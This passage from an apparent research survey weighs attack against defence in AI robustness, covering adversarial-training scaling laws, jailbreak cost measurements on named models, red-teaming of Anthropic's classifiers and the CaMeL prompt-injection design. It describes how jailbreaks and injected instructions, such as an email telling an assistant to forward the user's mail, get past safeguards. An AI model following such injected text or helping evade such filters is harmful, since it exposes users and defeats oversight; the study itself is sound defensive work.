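| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

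A developer who tested only the gradient-guided search would conclude that larger models are much safer, but a sensible attacker would use the templates. Even the 20-fold increase overstates how much harder the larger model is to fool, because most of the extra computation comes from running a larger model. It has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes roughly 14 times as much computation.

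More safety training does not always make a model harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of its training. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of fine-tuning, 67% after the second and 90% after the last.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, derived such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their experiments took 238 training runs. The networks used for the fits had between 6 and 316 million parameters and trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For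 synthetic images as good as real ones, one of their laws is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the loss *L* combines errors on unaltered and attacked images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects the 0.48. Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first two terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images. The computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises about 370-fold.

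Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

On this projection, *L* falls to 0.48 and accuracy rises to 89.8% as *N* and *D* grow without limit, so no amount of computing power would take the method past about 90%.

The laws showed that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters and more data beat it by about one percentage point using the same amount of training computation. Scaling up further produced the network that still leads RobustBench, at 73.71%.

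The ceiling is uncertain because it depends on extrapolating far beyond any network trained so far. A second formula, which also fits the runs with low-quality images, replaces the 0.48 with 0.52, and the same conversion then gives a ceiling of about 87%. All the runs used one type of convolutional network and one form of adversarial training, so a different method could follow a different law.

### How people did on the same images

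Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself caused part of the ceiling. The standard attacks had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to label the altered versions of these images. The three people then labelled the originals.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

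The team treated an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had created such a clear image of something else that the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. In the others, the original object was no longer recognisable. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, so the gap between them is still about 17 points.

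This result gives some support to the claim that robustness has a structural limit. If a small change can turn a horse into a convincing dog, no classifier can be expected to keep labelling the picture "horse", and some CIFAR-10 classes must lie closer together than researchers had assumed. But the invalid pictures make up only about 7% of the test set, and the network fails on 26%, so most of its failures are on pictures that people can still recognise.

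The human figures are rough. All three people tested belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so some of the "invalid" images were probably unclear before the attack. Above all, the attacks targeted the network, not the people. Someone who could compute attacks against human vision might lower the human score, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness in the sense used for networks.

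Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Part of the computation comes from running a ten-step attack in every training step, which makes each step take about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. Even 10<sup>30</sup> operations might not be enough, since the formula above gives about 89% at that scale.

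Later work has raised the best result by only about 1.3 points, with a transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues trained in 2025. In October 2025, McDonald, Lei and colleagues still described CIFAR-10 as unsolved in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, and cited the 2024 law as evidence that scaling up adversarial training is highly inefficient. Two of them had worked on that law, and nobody seems to have published a newer one for CIFAR-10.

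Scaling has brought larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet by more than 10 points, to 71% at a budget of 4/255. The study trained a network of about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The CIFAR-10 scaling law may therefore predict gains poorly on datasets where robust accuracy started lower.

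### The slope between attack and defence

The image law describes only the computing power the defender uses. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much both sides use. They tested ten sizes of Pythia, an older family of open language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion.

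In most of the experiments, the models classified inputs by choosing between two answers, so nobody had to judge whether an attack had succeeded. The six classification tasks were recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen chat models refused harmful requests. The attacker could add a short string of tokens to the input, and chose the tokens at random, by a gradient-guided search or by a search without gradients.

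Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the success rate rose between models of 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and on the word-length task, model size made no difference. Adding computation to the attack had a more dependable effect than enlarging the model, raising the success rate smoothly.

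Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model on 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most adversarial training on images. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more total computation.

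To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$C_{\text{attack}}=k\,(C_{\text{defence}})^{s}.$$

Here *C* is the computation each side uses, *k* is a constant and *s* is the slope of the line. If *s* = 1, an attacker has to double their computation whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. If *s* is less than 1, a smaller increase is enough.

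Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 for every model size they studied, but they do not print the values. If the slope were 0.5, for example, four times as much defence computation would only double the computation an attacker needs, because 4<sup>0.5</sup> = 2. Making attacks require ten times as much computation would take a hundred times as much defence computation. If both sides doubled their computation, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times the original amount to keep the same success rate and could use the rest to raise it.

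The slope doesn't show which side uses more computing power in total, because the attack figure covers a single input, whereas the defender trains the model once and that training protects against every later attack. If the slope is below 1, a defender can start with a large advantage and still see it shrink as both sides use more computing power.

### How larger models change the balance

A defender can also use more computing power by choosing a larger model. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they argue that attack could eventually require more computing power than defence if this trend continues. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns more training for one model, while the second compares models of different sizes.

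Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October, used the same public data to measure how the cost of defence grows with model size. The main analysis covers eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice. For each run, Canale recorded how much computation it took to bring the success rate of a fixed gradient-guided attack down to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. This cost grew as

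$$C_{\text{defence}}\propto N^{0.60},$$

where *N* is again the number of parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training. Pretraining, the initial training on general text, costs ten times as much for such a model. As a share of pretraining, the cost of defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

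The exponent of 0.60 relates the defender's compute to model size, not to the attacker's compute, so it is not the slope *s*. The attack in Canale's analysis has a fixed number of steps, and the compute for each step grows in proportion to *N*. A tenfold larger model therefore requires ten times as much compute to attack and four times as much to defend. Across model sizes, the attacker's compute grows as the defender's compute to the power 1/0.60, or about 1.7, which favours the defender.

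This advantage depends on which costs we count. If the defender pretrains the larger model only to gain robustness, both sides' costs rise about tenfold and the advantage disappears. Developers usually enlarge their models for other reasons, though, so it seems fair to leave pretraining out. The advantage also depends on who runs the model, because an attacker who sends prompts to a company's model pays the company's price, which may not rise in proportion to the model's size.

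Canale's results cover only small classifiers from one family of models and one type of attack. The exponents were 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for password matching and 0.49 for word length, but the margin of error for word length was too wide to classify the result under the rules set in advance. Howe and colleagues also trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute needed to attack small models and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but with so few sizes the exponent could lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

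### Attacks that the defender did not train against

These slopes describe a defender who trains against the attack that the attacker will use. Howe and colleagues tested models against attacks they had not been trained on. Training against the gradient-guided search also protected models of every size against the weaker search without gradients. Training on random strings gave small models only modest protection against the gradient-guided search, lowering the attack success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained less. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained on random strings reached the 10% target, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

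The defence failed more seriously when the threat model changed to let the attacker's string appear elsewhere in the text. During training, the string always came at the end. When Howe and colleagues moved it to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while some of the smaller ones stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. They ran this last test only once for each model because it took a lot of computation, but it suggests that the defence the models learned was partly specific to the string's position in training.

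Howe and colleagues report that the slope was even worse for the defender when the attack or threat model was new. Adversarial training on images has the same weakness. The slopes are therefore best read as estimates for a defender who has anticipated the attack.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training uses computation before an attack arrives. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use more computation after they receive an input. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to fool. They gave the models no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

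In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. In another set, the model answered questions from a web page that contained planted instructions. On most of these tasks, the success rate of a given attack fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, but attackers who used more computing power did better. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so the defender does not have to sacrifice accuracy on inputs that have not been attacked.

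Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the next three and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The results table lists the requested level of reasoning but not the computation used, so we cannot derive a slope from it.

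The study found several exceptions:

- Longer reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could rephrase harmful requests freely. It often found a harmless-sounding version that the rules arguably allowed. Zaremba and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the rules and the grading, but real content rules are ambiguous too.
- Some prompts made the model reason less, and it then became easier to fool. This worked much better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.
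- Unusually long reasoning could also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.
- An attacker with access to the model's internals could replace words with arbitrary numerical vectors. With enough unrestricted vectors, the attack succeeded almost every time.

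Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated some of this work on 12 open models, varying the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One of the models, QwQ-32B, ignored 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Its success rate in protecting a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, which agrees with the OpenAI results. These tests used fixed sets of attacks, so they do not show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

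Wu and colleagues also found a cost when attackers can read the reasoning. Each additional token is another chance to reveal something harmful. If the chance is at least *p* for each token, the probability that a chain of *L* tokens reveals something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With *p* = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one model, the share of cases in which the planted instruction did not affect the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose. This matters most when the reasoning itself can do damage, for example by revealing a secret, and less when the attacker needs the final answer to be wrong. Hiding the reasoning helps, but a model that uses external tools while it reasons can still cause harm before it answers.

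Extra reasoning is less effective at defending against altered images. In the OpenAI study, altered photographs fooled a version of o1 about 46% of the time when it reasoned little and 39% when it reasoned most. McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. They compared three related vision-language models, one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. The table shows each model's accuracy on 200 altered photographs and the number of steps a stronger attack, with full access to the model, needed to succeed. In the second test, the defender used more computation by repeating a part of the prompt that contradicted the attacker's goal.

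| Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Attack steps, no repetition | Attack steps, five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The attack with full access gives clearer support for their proposal. Extra computation made the attack about 2.5 times as long against the most robust model but only 1.2 times as long against the undefended one. The perturbation budget in that test was very large, at 64/255. With only 200 photographs, the differences between the gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points are too small to show that robust models benefit more. Model size did not substitute for adversarial training. Even with reasoning, two undefended models with 72 and 90 billion parameters scored only 18.0% and 27.5%, though on a harder version of the test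 with 1,000 possible answers.

These results suggest that the defender gains most by combining adversarial training, which makes the input intelligible, with reasoning, which applies the rules to it. They also weaken the argument from order of play, though the effect is limited so far and is weakest for harmful requests, where the rules are hardest to state.

### Automated research on both sides

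AI agents now help design attacks as well as carry them out. The automated attacker in the OpenAI study by Zaremba and colleagues was a small reasoning model that studied its failures and revised its approach for up to 25 attempts. Evidence that agents help defenders as much is harder to find. In principle, agents could help defenders by supplying the strong new attacks that adversarial training for language models lacks. The OpenAI study used its attacker only for testing, so it does not show whether a model trained against that attacker would resist the attacker's next version.

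## Tests of the safeguards on deployed AI systems

A safeguard is any layer meant to stop people from misusing a deployed model, such as refusal training, filters or account monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes two years of safeguard tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

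A yes-or-no test would give every system the same result, so testers measure the attacker's time or money, much as Ehghaghi and colleagues counted an attack's operations. These measures are also more useful to developers, because many attackers will give up, run out of money or lose their accounts before they succeed. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports a related proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It would grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, similar to how security engineers grade software flaws.

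### The layers around a model

The innermost layer of protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Around it, a developer can add a filter that checks the user's request, another that checks the answer as the model writes it, and a monitor that checks the model's hidden reasoning. Staff can also look for and ban suspicious accounts, and pay outsiders who report jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several layers, so that one can catch what another misses.

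Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detail about its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate artificial conversations for training the filters. When the rules change, the developer can generate new conversations and retrain the filters. This first version had one filter for requests and one for answers. It increased the computation required by 23% and refused 0.38% of requests in real traffic.

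Each filter saw only half of the conversation, so attackers could hide a request or an answer that made sense only when read with the other half. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. To save computation, they put a simpler check, called a linear probe, in front of it. The probe applies a short formula to values the model has already computed while writing its answer. For one open model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

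The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to the separate filter. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The combination works better than two separate filters because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes. The combined system also differs from the filters in the impossibility theorems, which work from outside the model.

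### Red-teaming Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack four versions of this system. They tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much harmful detail as one from an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack high-risk if it succeeded on at least six questions, and universal if it succeeded on all eight.

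| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found | Universal attacks found | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

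Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. The four universal attacks on the 2025 design had taken an average of 27 hours each.

The newest design saves a lot of computation. If the 2025 design in this comparison also added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, the newest one adds less than 1%. The new design contributed less to the fall in refusals, since Anthropic's later implementation of the old design already refused only 0.073% of traffic. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused is lower still.

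The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, with about a one in nine chance of producing one or none. The red-teamers were also not the strongest attackers available. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

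Later in 2026, an automated search did much better than the red-teamers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's latest deployed filter. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, so they had no reason to exaggerate the filter's weakness. They tested only the filter, not the company's other responses to an attack. An outsider running a long automated search would probably attract attention and might lose access before finishing.

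### How expert time has changed

The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading AI systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second, a roughly 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

This is real progress, but it does not mean that attacks in general became 40 times harder. The institute compared only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended fields. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a member of the institute, puts the time needed for an attack at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers can block biological misuse more easily because fewer harmless requests resemble it, and some of their filters cover only biological misuse.

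The two times also measure different kinds of work. The experts exploited a publicly known weakness in the first system, but had to invent an attack on the second. If someone publishes the seven-hour attack and the developer doesn't repair the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes. The time needed to attack a system therefore depends on how fast its developer finds and repairs weaknesses, as well as on how strong the system is on the day of the test.

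### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, compared four companies' models under the same conditions in July 2026. Its testers, Timm and colleagues, collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources. They made 1,000 random combinations of these and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. The attacks had to unlock 360 requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

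The testers worked in three rounds because running every attack on every request would have been impractical. An attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a field, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of all 72. They called an attack universal for that field if it passed the last round.

They estimated the cost for an attacker who tries random combinations, screens each on 8 requests and tests the survivors on 103. In simplified notation, the expected cost of the first universal jailbreak is

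$$\text{cost}=c\,(8+95\,s)\cdot\frac{1}{q}\cdot r.$$

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that survive the screening, and *q* is the share that survive both tests. *r* is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if many are variants of one idea. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations survive the screening, 2% survive both tests, and *r* is 1. On average, the attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 50 combinations, which costs about $44 in total.

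| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found | Expected cost of the first, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |
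| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. That is the average spending per jailbreak found in the random search. The formula gives a somewhat higher cost for an attacker who needs only one, because many of the jailbreaks resemble each other. Both figures exclude wages and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

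The $14,200 for the other two models is a statistical bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300. The bound is the same in every case without a success, including biology on Grok 4.5, because it depends on how many combinations the testers tried rather than how strong each model's safeguards are. It applies only to random combinations of these techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the testers deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

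The biology results need particular caution because the automatic graders missed 33% of the real successes there, compared with 24% overall, in a sample of 600 answers that people checked. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. Grading errors can't explain the gap between developers, which is much too large. The checked answers included 100 random attempts on an earlier Claude model and 100 on an earlier GPT model, and people found no successes in either group.

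Two months earlier, three members of the same team had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three attacks they judged to be within reach of unskilled people succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters to block an attack that was already public.

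### Models released since July

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found the same pattern in November in a newer Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly and with up to 99.4% under attack. Both Chinese models would have appeared almost perfectly safe in a test that used only direct requests.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, lists the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds against the newest American models. The company collects many of its attacks through public competitions.

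| Model | Chemical weapons, success per attempt | Biological weapons, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low but not negligible for someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. We cannot compare these figures directly with FAR.AI's, because succeeding once is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests. In a Gray Swan competition in late November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so large differences between models remain.

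### What a jailbroken model can still do

Complicated jailbreaks often make a model perform worse, which gave developers one reason to worry less about them. The model has to decode a disguised request or follow strange instructions as well as do the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks that had beaten the older filters.

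Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Much of the difference arose because stronger models could decode disguises that weaker ones could not. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and versions of the attack that evaded the filter better did not reduce it further.

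Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect test of whether a model can help someone carry out a long project. Jailbreaks reduced the models' performance more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. A jailbreak may therefore still hinder complex work, but Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on this when they argue that a model is safe.

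### Why developers differ so much

The gap between developers suggests that much of the attacker's success comes from neglect. All four companies in the July test sell access to advanced models through their own servers, and all could use the same published defences. FAR.AI concludes in its announcement that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". The UK AI Security Institute also attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort put into them. When it compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Buyers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to misuse.

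Changes at a single developer support this view. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. The other fields did not improve, as we would expect if the developer had worked only on biology. F5, a company that sells security products, publishes a separate index on which higher scores mean better security. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, against 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom in August, according to F5 (2026). But in a later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third with 93.31. One company's index cannot show that Grok 4.7 would withstand other attacks, but a basic limit on defence could hardly have caused the earlier low scores if the developer could raise them so quickly.

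These comparisons show that weak developers can catch up with strong ones, but not that strong developers are secure. Claude Fable 5 is an example. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had addressed the problem. FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks two weeks after that, so its finding of no universal jailbreak applies to the repaired model.

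*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's review of earlier work, is less optimistic. It reports that FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5 helped OpenAI improve that model's safeguards, but that many of the problems FAR.AI finds have "no technical solutions" yet. These statements can both be true because known methods stop the common attacks in the July test, but nobody has shown that they stop a patient attacker who adapts.

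On this evidence, the artefact explanation accounts well for the cheapest attacks, which cost tens or hundreds of dollars, but it is much less certain for the expensive ones. Anthropic's filters were among the best available and had survived more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, yet an automated search evaded them. This could be due to a structural limit or to Anthropic not yet having trained the filters against that search.

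### Models that anyone can download

Defenders are worse off when a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then run and alter the model on their own computers. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that a company hosting its own model can still patch it, limit access, take it offline and watch how customers use it. A developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over the copies. Users can switch off the filters and, using few resources, remove the refusals learned in training. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

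Publishing the weights therefore gives the attacker the advantage of moving last. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some testers account for the loss of the outer layers of defence. For the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), testers accessed closed models through the developers' own services but ran open-weight models themselves without filters, as a determined attacker would.

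Training can still make an open-weight model better at refusing. F5 Labs reported in July that one downloadable model had matched security scores that only closed models had achieved a few months earlier, while another, GLM-5.2, combined high capability with a security score of 46.58. But these scores apply to the models before anyone has altered them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a more lasting approach, because the model then has less harmful knowledge to reveal. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, though it is unclear how precisely developers can target the material.

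The harm a weak safeguard permits also depends on what the model can do. In a joint evaluation by the US and UK governments' AI institutes, published by NIST, the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. But in an attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

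Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore give defenders time even if open-weight models have weak ones. The UK AI Security Institute calls this an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability exists but most attackers cannot yet use it. Its length depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In its 2025 report, the institute estimated that they were four to eight months behind.

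## Systems designed to stay safe when the model is fooled

The defences examined so far try to make a model, or a filter beside it, give the right answer under attack. The designer of a larger system can instead accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what they gain by it. On this view, much of the attacker's advantage comes from the conditions of the attack, some of which the designer controls.

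### Which attackers the usual rules describe

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) found few real attackers who fit the small-perturbation setting, in which an attacker may change a given photograph only in ways a person would not notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer can write a new message. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they must preserve. Someone who streams a pirated football match must keep it watchable but can crop it or add a border. Other attackers need only avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything they like.

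An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it, because every classifier gets some ordinary inputs wrong. Adversarial training can even help this attacker, because robust networks make more of these errors.

This critique leaves open who has the advantage, but it means that results for small perturbations can't settle the question. Real attackers can often do more than a perturbation budget allows, but they also face limits that the budget leaves out, such as restrictions on what a system lets a fooled model do. Designers have used such limits most against prompt injection.

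### CaMeL and an untrusted email

A language model receives its user's request and any outside text as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that does not depend on the model to make that distinction. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

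Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through an example. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Anyone could have written that email, and it may contain an order to forward the user's mail to a stranger. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, asks a second model for Bob's address and sends a reminder to that address.
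2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its origin. Because the address came from the email, it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that someone has written for the sending tool. If the policy allows only known addresses, the interpreter asks the user to approve an unknown one.

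Even if the email completely deceives the quarantined model, the assistant won't forward the user's mail, because the program has no step that does so and nothing in the email can add one. This property is called control-flow integrity. The quarantined model can still return the wrong address. In a simpler two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, the reminder would then go to the attacker, which is why CaMeL adds the labels and the policy check. The attacker could still name another of the user's known contacts, and the policy would let the reminder through.

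The guarantee holds whatever the injected text says, so an attacker gains nothing from studying the quarantined model before choosing an attack. Like a robustness certificate for an image, it covers every attack of a stated kind. It assumes that the user's own request is honest and that the interpreter works correctly.

### The cost in completed tasks

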